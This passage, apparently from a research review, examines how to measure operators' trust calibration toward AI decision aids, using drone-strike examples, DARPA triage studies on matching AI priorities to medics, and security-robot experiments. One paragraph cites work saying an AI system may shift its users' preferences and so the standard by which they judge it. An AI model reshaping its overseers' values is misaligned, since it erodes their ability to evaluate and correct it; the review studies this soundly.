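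A second number, the criterion, c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], measures the operator's general readiness to accept. A negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. The priorities display moves the criterion from −0.95 to −0.22, so the operator becomes more cautious as well as more discerning. The other display increases caution without changing discernment.

How cautious the operator should be depends on how often the drone errs and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, sets out the standard formula. Adapted to the drone, the operator should accept a recommendation when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with right advice as with wrong advice, where

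β = (share of wrong advice ÷ share of right advice) × (cost of a mistaken strike ÷ cost of a missed target).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, β is 20/80, or 0.25, and the operator should accept a recommendation unless the evidence is more than four times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. By that standard, the operator with the priorities display is slightly too cautious and could reach about 90 correct outcomes by accepting more often. That operator's caution is about right if a mistaken strike is two and a half times as bad as a missed target. Many people would say it is far worse than that, in which case the operator should reject even more. The best level of acceptance therefore depends on a value judgement, even when every recommendation is plainly right or wrong.

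Measuring calibration also requires enough decisions. With 20 wrong recommendations, an observed false-alarm rate of 20 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 42 percent. An operator who accepted none of the 20 would have an infinite d-prime, so researchers usually add half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns 0/20 into 0.5/21. Pooling many operators or giving each of them more decisions is better.

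### Choosing the right denominator

In the example without a display, the operator accepts 12 wrong recommendations, which are 12 percent of all recommendations, 14 percent of the accepted ones, and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Only the last figure describes how the operator handles errors. Suppose a better drone makes 5 errors per 100 recommendations, and the operator still accepts 60 percent of them. The operator now accepts 3 wrong recommendations per 100 instead of 12, and so looks four times as careful despite accepting the same share of errors.

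*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the split matters. Adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it tends to raise the combined score.

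Another difficulty is that people often agree with a system before they have heard from it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people received AI advice. Most of the experiments asked participants for an answer, showed them the advice and then let them change their answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Some researchers look only at cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps that answer when the advice is wrong.

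These measures can give quite a different picture of the same operator. Suppose the operator without a display initially disagreed with 10 of the 80 right recommendations, then accepted 6 of those 10. Relative AI reliance is 60 percent, although the operator accepted 95 percent of right advice overall. If the operator's initial decision was correct for 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and the operator kept to it in 8 of those cases, relative self-reliance is 67 percent. For these disagreements alone, d-prime is about 0.7 instead of 1.4, because the easy cases, where operator and drone agreed from the start, are excluded.

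Real figures for disagreements are often worse. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right advice 34 percent of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80 percent of the time, which gives a d-prime of only about 0.4. People mostly kept their first answer, so they avoided most of the bad advice but also missed much of the good. Because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, they lost more than they gained by doing so.

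Studies need to measure both how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong, because a change to a system can improve one rate and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first rate compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered the second compared with no explanation.

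Two simpler metrics, the agreement rate and the switch rate, do not measure calibration because neither depends on whether the advice was right. The agreement rate is how often the final answer matches the advice. The switch rate, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it, is how often people accept advice that contradicts their first answer.

### Overrides and response times

The two-step design suits a decision-support system but not an autonomous weapon, because the weapon's supervisor gives no first answer and relies on the weapon mostly by not intervening. Researchers can still measure how often the supervisor intervenes and whether the interventions come at the right times.

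Porter and Fealing's experiment had this form, though with a much duller task. The 294 online participants sorted live cartridges from empty casings with an automated system called Helper, which was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. Helper announced where it would send each box. Participants could let it proceed by doing nothing, or press the space bar to take over the sorting, which added a one-second delay. Participants who had stopped paying attention would have looked the same as those who trusted Helper completely, so the researchers sometimes showed a biohazard box that participants had to clear with a different key. A study of weapon supervisors would need a similar check.

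Response time is another clue to trust calibration. An operator who approves a strike in two seconds cannot have read a display that takes five seconds to read. A long pause is harder to interpret, because the operator may have been checking the drone's reasons or may have been confused by them. Response time is most useful alongside accuracy, for example to see whether operators slow down for wrong recommendations and then reject them.

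### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

In the second part of their experiment, Porter and Fealing checked whether TOAST scores predicted behaviour. Participants decided in advance whether to have Helper sort a group of four boxes, and the penalty for each mistake ranged from 1 to 100 points. As penalties rose, more people chose to sort by hand. Participants' TOAST scores at the end of the experiment were essentially uncorrelated with how strongly their choices responded to the penalty (r = −0.03).

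This result is less decisive than it looks. The behavioural measure was how a person responded to rising penalties, but someone could trust Helper greatly and still take over when a lot was at stake. The penalties also had a modest effect, with between 56 and 69 percent of participants sorting by hand at every level. The stakes were small too, since the points counted towards a bonus of only 50 cents.

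A later experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), did find that people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often (r = 0.425). Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the advice, so a questionnaire can predict this behaviour only to some extent.

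How much a person relies on a system can depend on workload, boredom and social discomfort as well as trust. Porter and Fealing note that a person may rely on a system simply because the task is dull. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their teachers more than AI but turned to AI more, because asking a teacher was socially harder. A junior soldier might similarly consult a machine instead of bothering an officer.

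The two measures also differ in scope, because a questionnaire records one opinion of the whole system, while reliance varies from case to case. Raees and Papangelis add that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. This is a particular danger in research on disclosed priorities, because the priorities disclosed may be the ones operators want to hear.

Even a perfect correlation between trust scores and acceptance would not measure calibration, because the operators with the highest scores would accept the most wrong advice as well as the most right advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related distinction between the loss from following a system too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell good cases from bad. Training that changes an operator's general attitude could reduce the first kind of loss,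 but reducing the second calls for better information about each decision.

### Measuring trust in live exercises

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The Army's work on its questionnaire is a rare attempt to study soldiers with actual weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. (An earlier abstract gives "over 80", probably because it leaves out a demonstration and the live-fire event, which together had 34.)

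The events ranged from a table-top war game to live fire. In the war game, thirteen soldiers fought with the armed drones and four-legged robots that the Army might have in 2030 and 2040. Another event was three weeks of day and night mock battles with simulated munitions. Eleven members of one platoon trained with an armed drone and took it on missions. They filled in questionnaires before and after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's. The researchers used data from the war game and the mock battles, including the errors soldiers and machines made, to build a virtual environment. There, 26 soldiers used simulated versions of the weapons, and the researchers could measure reliance as well as ratings.

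During the mock battles, operators wore body cameras and audio recorders, commanders wore audio recorders, and the researchers followed the troops with their own cameras. Recordings can capture behaviour that a questionnaire misses. For instance, an operator might rate the drone highly but still send a scout to confirm each target.

The live-fire event came closest to a controlled experiment. Eighteen soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on fixed targets, in three groups that experienced different levels of success. The drops ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers were to fire a weapon mounted on a four-legged robot, but it malfunctioned, and only four aligned its sights and finished a round of practice. With early hardware, soldiers' trust may depend mostly on whether the system works at all, and little on its priorities.

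Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data in 2025, and their paper gives no trust scores or reliance rates. The table of right and wrong advice is also hard to fill in from such exercises, because someone has to establish afterwards whether each recommendation was right. A mock battle produces few recommendations, each under different conditions, and if the system is reliable, even fewer will be errors for operators to catch. Researchers can plant errors in a simulation, but doing so with live munitions would be dangerous. Soldiers also know that they are on camera and that the targets are not people. A sensible programme would probably count decisions in simulation and use field exercises to check whether soldiers behave the same way there.

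### When no answer is correct

All the behavioural measures assume that somebody can say which recommendations were right. This is reasonable if the drone has mistaken a tractor for a tank, but much less clearly so if it has identified everything correctly and recommends a strike with a 10 percent risk to bystanders. One commander might accept that risk and another refuse it, and no later investigation of the facts would show who was right. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested their measures on tasks with a fixed correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise notes that moral and personal advice may have no single correct answer.

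In the example of 100 recommendations, suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong ones were cases of mistaken identity. In the other 8, the drone had its facts right but gave less weight to civilians than the commander would have. Without the display, the operator accepted all 8 of these and 4 of the mistaken identities. With it, the operator saw how little weight the drone gave to civilians and rejected all 8, but still accepted 4 of the mistaken identities.

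| Who decides what counts as right | d-prime without display | d-prime with display | Correct outcomes without display | Correct outcomes with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander's priorities | 1.4 | 2.1 | 84 | 88 |
| The drone's priorities | 2.1 | 1.3 | 92 | 80 |

The display improved calibration when measured against the commander's priorities, but worsened it when measured against the drone's own, by which the 8 disputed strikes were right. The operator's actions were the same in both rows, so a researcher who reports a single figure has chosen whose priorities to use, perhaps without noticing.

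One solution is to judge recommendations against an agreed rule. If the rules of engagement forbid a strike with more than a 5 percent risk to civilians, a recommendation to strike at 10 percent is wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* takes a strict version of this approach and counts refusing to act as a false alarm when no written rule is broken. Under this standard, the person should instead raise the concern with whoever has the authority to decide. This gives every case an answer, but it measures obedience to the rules, which often leave hard cases open. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, which also requires someone to decide first what counts as unfair.

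Another approach measures priority match by comparing the drone's choice with one the operator made earlier, without its advice. This shows whether the operator would endorse the drone's decision, but an operator with poor judgement could perfectly match a drone that makes poor decisions.

Researchers can also ask operators to predict what the system will do. If a drone will either strike or wait, the prediction is right or wrong even when people dispute the choice. This is perhaps the fairest test for disclosed priorities, because it checks whether the operator has learned what the disclosure was meant to convey. An operator who correctly predicts a strike but objects to it can refuse to delegate that kind of case. That operator understands the drone and disagrees with its choice, so the refusal isn't a calibration error.

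## Do people trust a system more when its priorities match their own?

DARPA's In the Moment programme has produced most of the evidence on whether military personnel trust a system more when it makes hard choices the way they would. So far, all of that evidence concerns medical triage. The researchers call this similarity in decision-making "alignment", but "priority match" is clearer because "alignment" has many other meanings in AI.

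The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*). Someone who delegates doesn't review each decision, and so has to judge the system beforehand. This is closer to launching an autonomous weapon than to approving a recommended strike. The programme's second phase aims at delegation with the human off the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the companies that built the software.

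### Why DARPA chose triage

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced the programme and described a difficult decision as one where no option is clearly right and even respected experts would disagree, with little time, uncertain facts and conflicting values. Engineers can test a self-driving car against the rules of the road, but they have no such rules for choosing which of two badly wounded soldiers to save when there is time to save only one. Turek, who managed the programme at the time, also argued that fixed risk values would not suit the military, because a commander's intent changes with the situation.

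Triage fits this definition well. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek said triage lets researchers study trust and delegation in some of the hardest decisions there are. The first phase of the research covered small units far from a hospital, and the second covered mass-casualty events.

The programme had no answer key, so it borrowed a method from medical imaging. Because radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ or a diseased area ends, researchers collect outlines from many experts and check whether the software's outline falls within their spread. DARPA planned to compare an algorithm's triage decisions with those of trusted humans in the same way.

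In the planned experiment, triage professionals would see decisions made by an algorithm given the key human attributes, a baseline algorithm not given them, and a human professional. Without knowing who had made which decisions, they would say whom they would delegate to. DARPA hired CACI to run the evaluation and other companies to build the algorithms.

### The early experiments

The first results were mixed. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of studies that began with ten people, some of them medical professionals. Their triage choices fell into recognisable clusters, which suggested that people have measurable decision styles.

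The researchers then ran a larger "dry run" with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. It covered two attributes: how strongly a person tries to save the greatest number of lives, and how strongly they favour patients likely to recover good physical function. Participants first made their own choices in written and virtual-reality scenarios. They then reviewed decisions by anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they would be to delegate to it. Nobody told them whether a decision-maker was a person or a machine, and they saw no scores or explanations.

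The researchers measured how closely a person's priorities matched a system's by turning the choices of each into a distribution, a curve showing how strongly they favour an attribute and how much this varies. They compared the two curves using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a medic chooses to save more lives in 8 cases out of 10. In a simplified version of the calculation, a system that does so in 7 cases out of 10 has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic, while one that does so in only 2 has a divergence of about 0.28.

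A close match on this measure doesn't guarantee agreement on particular cases. If the medic and a system judge the same 10 cases and each chooses to save more lives in 8 of them, their divergence is 0. But they disagree on 4 of the 10 if the medic's two exceptions are both different from the system's.

In the dry run, match did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues explained this largely as a measurement problem. They had estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions but asked only about 12 per attribute. Participants also often found the scenarios too unclear to apply their usual approach with confidence. Both explanations are reasonable, but a true effect close to zero could also have produced this result.

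For the next study, the researchers added a numerical estimate of how badly each patient was injured and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. This time, match scores predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. The researchers then developed a new scoring method that estimates a person's profile by comparing their answers with those of a larger group. When they rescored the same experiment this way, match scores predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. This result is suggestive, but it needs to be tested on new participants because the researchers chose the new method after the first one failed.

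### Sixty-four military medics

In a later study, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 new participants from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, emergency medical technicians or physician assistants. The analysis covers 64 people.

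The study used four attributes, so it is not a direct repeat of the earlier work:

- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, for instance by treating a victim before an attacker.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how much priority someone gives to their own safety when there is danger during triage.
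- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Each participant first answered questions that measured these attributes. The researchers then picked the target profiles most and least like the participant's and had language models make triage decisions to fit them. The participant saw decisions by the matched system, the mismatched system and a baseline model with no target profile, and rated their trust in each. In forced-choice questions, participants also picked which decision-maker they would delegate to.

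People trusted a decision-maker more when its choices were closer to their own. The correlation between similarity and trust was .22 when the systems were matched on a single attribute (189 ratings by 63 people) and .23 when they were matched on several (256 ratings by 64 people). Chance alone would be unlikely to produce either result.

Both correlations are small. Differences in match accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings (.22 squared is about .05). If both measures followed a normal curve, about 57 percent of the decision-makers with above-average match would receive above-average trust, compared with 43 percent of those with below-average match.

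The forced-choice results look much more impressive, with participants choosing the matched system over the baseline 85 percent of the time. Each one-unit rise in match multiplied the odds of choosing the matched system by 2.75, so a medic with even odds of choosing it would then choose it about 73 percent of the time. McVay and colleagues do not explain what one unit of match represents, so it is hard to say whether this is a large effect.

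Trust ratings can correlate only weakly with how well a system's priorities match a person's own, even when most people choose the matched system over the baseline. Some people give everyone high ratings and others give everyone low ones, which adds variation unrelated to the match. These habits matter much less in a forced choice, because each person compares two decision-makers directly. A slight preference can also be enough to decide the choice, so a medic who trusted the matched system only a little more than the baseline might pick it every time.

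The 85 percent figure also depends on the alternatives offered. Medics preferred a system tuned to them over an untuned one, perhaps because the untuned one made choices that few medics would make. The odds ratio is partial evidence against this explanation, because the preference grew with the closeness of the match. The reported choice was only between two machines, so it does not show how many medics would have delegated to either one if they could have kept the decision or given it to a colleague. DARPA's original plan included a human professional for comparison, but McVay and colleagues give no results for one.

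The result also meets the programme's own target. Kitware reports that the second phase aimed to raise the preference for matched systems over baseline ones from 60 to 85 percent. Meeting that target is no reason to doubt the figure. But employees of Kitware, which built some of the systems, and CACI, which ran the evaluation, helped write the presentation, so an independent team should repeat the study.

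The profiles, though based on written answers, seem to reflect how people act. When McVay and colleagues put participants into more open virtual-reality scenarios, the profiles predicted behaviour such as the order in which participants treated and evacuated casualties and how they reacted to a threat.

The claim also appears in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published online in October 2025 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. This paper also concerns decisions on which experts disagree, such as the triage of critical casualties.

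### The British trials

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The trials used equipment and methods from DARPA's programme, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment as a participating unit.

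The researchers measured how participants weighed merit, affiliation, the number of lives saved and patients' later quality of life. Participants worked through mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and judged whether they would trust it enough to delegate. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

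Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026. Langford's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported in April that analysis was still under way, and no findings appear to have come out since. The trials show that another country's armed forces take the idea seriously, but they don't yet add to the evidence that it works.

Participants who don't know they are judging an AI should base their ratings mainly on its decisions. If they knew, some might rate it lower because they dislike the idea of a machine making life-and-death decisions, and others might rate it higher because they expect a machine to be more objective. But operators in service will know. Matching priorities could affect their trust less if they think a machine's apparent values are only an imitation, or more if they worry more about a machine's values than about a colleague's. An experiment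 could test this by telling half of its participants beforehand that they are judging an AI.

In the American studies, the matched system had priorities similar to those of the person judging it. Dstl, however, hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners, which would let them treat larger groups of casualties faster. If the American results hold, a junior medic whose priorities differed from the experienced medic's would trust such a system less, even if the experienced medic had better judgement.

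### Agreement and explanations among civilians

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations add to the effect of matching priorities. It was a pilot study for the same programme, with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. The researchers recruited most of them on Reddit.

Participants made four triage choices. They then saw what a "synthetic decision-maker" did in four similar cases, each paired with one of their own, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. For example, if a participant's case involved a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, the paired case did too, but with a different child and injury. The decision-maker made either the same kind of choice as the participant or the opposite one. Some participants could press a button to read an explanation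 of its choice, some saw the explanation automatically, and some got none.

When the decision-maker agreed with people, the odds that they gave it a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high (p = .02). The correlation between agreement and trust was .15 in the Reddit group, which means agreement accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in trust. It was .22 in a smaller group from Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks. These correlations are similar to the medics' or weaker, although the civilians had no professional training to shape their priorities.

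Without an explanation, the odds of a higher trust rating were 0.64 times the odds with one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .10). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both a large loss of trust and no loss. Ratings were almost the same whether people saw the explanation automatically or had to press a button to see it.

Smith and colleagues' statistics do not support their conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision-maker, and so reinforce trust more than they create it. The table shows the odds of a higher trust rating in each situation, calculated from their model's coefficients. The odds for someone who disagreed with the decision-maker and could press a button for an explanation are set at 1.

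| | Explanation behind a button | Explanation shown | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker disagreed with participant | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Decision-maker agreed with participant | 1.88 | 1.86 | 1.68 |

Removing the explanation reduced the odds by 36 percent when people disagreed with the decision-maker and by about 10 percent when they agreed. If anything, explanations mattered more to people who disagreed, but this difference could easily be due to chance, because neither test of whether the effect of explanations depended on agreement came close to significance (p = .36 and p = .89). The study supports a modest effect of agreement but does not settle whether explanations help.

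### Is the extra trust deserved?

In all these studies, participants learned about a system's priorities from its decisions, not from a statement such as "saves the most lives first, protects its own unit second". They may have worked out the priorities, or they may only have noticed that the system kept doing what they would have done. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about disclosed priorities. They suggest that stating a system's priorities could raise trust among operators who share them and lower it among those who don't.

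A more serious objection is that matching favours a system that agrees with the medic, even when both share the same poor judgement. People may also see a system that agrees with them as more competent, because they assume their own answers are right. The experiments cannot separate trust based on perceived competence from trust based on shared values.

The programme replies that its decisions have no right answer. This is a fair reply for a narrow class of choices. If two patients have equally severe injuries and equal chances of survival, a medic could treat either the nearer or the younger one first without making a mistake. For such choices, it is reasonable for people to trust a system more when it shares their priorities, because it is more likely to serve their goals.

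But even when a decision has no single right answer, some answers can still be wrong. Under the imaging method that inspired the programme, an outline that no expert would draw fails the test. Matching a system to one user removes that protection if the user is an outlier. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases, for example by giving lower priority to patients with severe disabilities, and they want military doctrine to limit how far a system can follow its user's priorities.

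Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, so it works as a tie-breaker. Without that limit, a system matched to a medic with a strong affiliation focus might treat a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy. This would break the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, but the medic might trust the system more for doing it.

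Most real decisions depend on facts as well as priorities. The medics and civilians in these studies received descriptions of the casualties and judged the choices a decision-maker made from those descriptions. None of the studies reports planting factual errors, such as a misread pulse, so they cannot show whether people who share a system's priorities become less likely to notice its mistakes.

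In the earlier drone example, the operator without a display accepted 4 of the 12 mistaken identities and all 8 strikes that gave too little weight to civilians by the commander's standards. Suppose engineers match the drone's priorities to the commander's, which eliminates those 8 strikes. If the operator also checks less carefully and accepts 8 of the 12 mistaken identities, total bad strikes fall from 12 to 8, but strikes on misidentified targets double from 4 to 8. Whether matching helps depends on how much less carefully the operator checks, which nobody has measured.

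In *When should machines decide?* (2024), its podcast episode about the programme, DARPA describes its aim as AI that people are willing to trust without being "foolish to do so". Turek likewise presents the match score as a way to establish appropriate trust. The published results cover only people's willingness to trust, not whether that trust is warranted.

### From triage to attack

Cohn and colleagues argue that their approach extends beyond medicine, including to rules of engagement, because both fields involve fast decisions, uncertainty and ethical trade-offs, but they have not tested this. The programme's next step is cyber defence, where, as Kitware explains, a system has to balance keeping data secret, accurate and available. Success there would show that matching priorities matter outside medicine, but it would show little about decisions to kill.

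Some of the attributes have counterparts in an attack. A soldier who gives personal safety a high priority in triage might also accept more risk to civilians to protect friendly troops. But a medic chooses among people who all need help, while an operator may have to decide whether a person is a lawful target. Enemies also try to deceive targeting systems, which makes factual errors more likely and an operator's trust more dangerous.

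Medical triage and weapons may differ most in whose priorities should count. Doctrine leaves medics some room for personal judgement when injuries are similar. Rules of engagement exist partly to stop soldiers from applying their own priorities to the use of force. A drone matched to an aggressive operator might win that operator's trust by recommending strikes that a more cautious commander would forbid. It would make more sense to match a weapon system to the commander's lawful orders and then test whether operators trust it appropriately, including those who would have chosen differently.

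## Does telling operators the priorities add anything to seeing the decisions?

In the triage studies for DARPA, participants saw only a system's decisions. A written statement of the system's priorities would save operators from having to infer them. It could also show operators in advance where the system will choose differently from them, so they can take over in those cases and leave the rest to the system.

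The drone from the earlier examples strikes when the ratio of extra mission value to extra civilian risk exceeds *w*, the weight it gives to harm. Suppose *w* is 2 but the commander would use 5. Both would strike when the ratio is above 5 and wait when it is below 2. Between 2 and 5, the drone strikes and the commander would not. The original example, with a ratio of 3.75, falls in this range. If 15 of every 100 decisions fall there, an operator who knows both weights can review those 15 and delegate the rest.

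An operator who only watches the drone could learn the same thing, but more slowly. After ten decisions, there is about a one in five chance that none came from the disputed range.

The method depends on the drone's estimates, because a crowd it fails to detect will not affect the ratio. It also assumes that the operator's priorities stay the same. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that an AI system may change its users' preferences and goals, and therefore the standard by which they judge it. An operator who works with a weight of 2 every day for months may come to think of 2 as normal.

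To test whether telling operators the priorities adds anything, researchers would show two groups the same decisions, tell only one group the priorities, and compare how well the groups predict the system's behavior and when they take control from it. No published experiment seems to have done this with a weapon or anything like one, but several have tested parts of this design with other systems.

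### A partner with stated goals

In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Lee (2024) told people about a partner's goals and then let them delegate. The study concerns advice on choosing patients at a civilian clinic. The 132 participants each played a family doctor who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had scores from 1 to 5 for profit, severity and "relationship", roughly the value of giving that patient time and care. Lee told participants to collect as many points as possible while keeping total relationship points at least 10 above total profit points. The clinic would lose 10 percent of its clients for each point short of that target.

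After making their selection, participants met a fictional partner, either a person or a machine. Three sentences described what the partner was, where it had worked and how it usually ranked profit and relationship. Participants also saw the partner's point totals, but not which patients it had picked. They could then keep their own selection or accept the partner's.

Of the 66 people whose partner shared the assigned goals, 39 delegated, 24 of them to a human and 15 to a machine. None of the 66 people whose partner had conflicting goals delegated.

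That zero is weaker evidence for disclosure than it looks. The partners with conflicting goals also missed the 10-point target. Participants could see this by subtracting one total from the other, which gave them a good reason to refuse without reading the description. The study had no group that saw only the totals, so it cannot show what the description added.

The refusals by people with a well-matched partner are more informative. That partner's selection was the best possible under the assigned rules, yet 27 people turned it down. Five of them had already found an equally good selection, so the other 22 ended with a worse result by the study's standard. But some participants were pursuing their own goals. Across the whole study, 42 people did this, and 38 of them put the sickest patients first, which lowered their scores by about 7 points out of a possible 153. Several said that severity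 should always come first in health care. A system can therefore state the official priorities, follow them perfectly and still make decisions that its user disagrees with.

Lee reports no significant difference between human and machine partners, but the test compared only the numbers of people who delegated, 24 to the human and 15 to the machine. If each group had 33 people, a test that also counts those who refused gives a p-value of about .02, so people probably preferred the human. In interviews, some said they had accepted the human partner's selection to spare that person's feelings or help that person's career, so delegation in this study partly reflects politeness.

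### A security robot with good intentions

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues ran the experiments closest to an armed system. They studied a robot that guards a checkpoint and decides for itself when to use a non-lethal weapon. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-minute video in which the robot checks the badges of three men. It lets two through and refuses the third, who looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning and then turns a high-intensity strobe light on him. The researchers designed the scene so that viewers could not be sure whether the man or the robot was at fault.

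In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of this kind. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and its stated social intent. Reliability affected both how trustworthy people thought the robot was and their trust in it, meaning their willingness to make themselves vulnerable to it. Stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness. A statement of good intentions apparently changes people's opinion of a robot more easily than their willingness to depend on it.

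A later experiment did find an effect on trust. The 340 online participants in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) trusted a security robot described as having benevolent intentions more than one described as having self-protective intentions. Stated intent seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to act. One would expect this, since a machine's priorities matter little if it has no choices to make. The result also suggests that disclosure could affect trust more with autonomous weapons than with advisory systems whose every recommendation a person reviews.

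But these experiments mainly measure approval. The participants were members of the public who watched or read about a robot they would never operate. Gallimore and colleagues measured the robot's integrity partly with the statement "I like the robot's values", and people who have just learned that a robot's priorities are good will naturally agree with that. Participants didn't have to predict whether the robot would use the strobe, or stop it from dazzling the wrong person.

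Approval may not lead to reliance either. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025), a study of social robots, found that people's cognitive trust, which was linked to the robot's competence, predicted whether they delegated tasks to it. Their affective trust, which was linked to its personality, had no significant effect. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) compared how willing people were to help a friendly robot that talked about its limitations and a capable one that talked about its intentions. It found no benefit from stated intentions, but because the robot's personality changed along with its message, it is hard to know which made the difference.

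Knowing a system's priorities may matter more after something has gone wrong. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which people more readily forgave an AI system's errors if they believed it followed ethically sound principles. This fits the earlier suggestion that an operator who knows a drone's priorities might forgive an occasional miss. Whether forgiveness is good depends on the cause of the miss. An operator who excuses a mistaken strike because the drone "puts civilians first" may overlook a faulty sensor.

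Keswani and colleagues also asked 150 Americans to choose between three hypothetical AI systems with equal accuracy. One hid its reasoning, one explained reasoning that could feel "unfamiliar or foreign", and one explained reasoning designed to mirror that of "a thoughtful, informed person". A majority preferred the third system for military targeting and for 4 of the 15 other fields. However, the wording of the descriptions favored this answer, and as with the security robot, the survey measured people's preferences.

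### Explaining the weights

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT have studied what people learn when they are told a robot's priorities. Engineers often write these priorities as a reward function, a weighted sum of features much like the goal function that TNO proposed for military systems. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah were particularly interested in robots that try to infer a person's goals. Someone who can see what the robot has misunderstood can correct it sooner.

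*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation. Stating the reward directly helped people understand it, regardless of how many features it had. But people found longer reward functions harder to understand, and full or nearly full information increased their workload. Apart from direct statements, the best approach was to group features under broader headings, which was also associated with lower workload in complex settings. For example, a drone with separate penalties for endangering schools, clinics, markets and homes might display a single entry for "places with civilians".

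*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) distinguishes knowing a robot's features and weights from knowing what it will do. Operators can take over at the right moment only if they can foresee the robot's behaviour. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) reports tests of both kinds of knowledge in two simple tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples.

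To measure how well people knew the weights, the researchers asked them to rank the features by importance, then split each ranking into pairs. The score is the number of pairs that appear in both the person's ranking and the true one, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both rankings. Suppose a drone ranks civilian safety first, mission value second and fuel third, but its operator swaps the last two. The two rankings share two pairs (safety over mission value and safety over fuel) out of four distinct pairs, so the operator scores 0.5.

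The researchers also needed explanations with different amounts of detail. They generated these with the information bottleneck, a method that groups features so as to maximise

I(*Y*; *Z*) − β I(*X*; *Z*),

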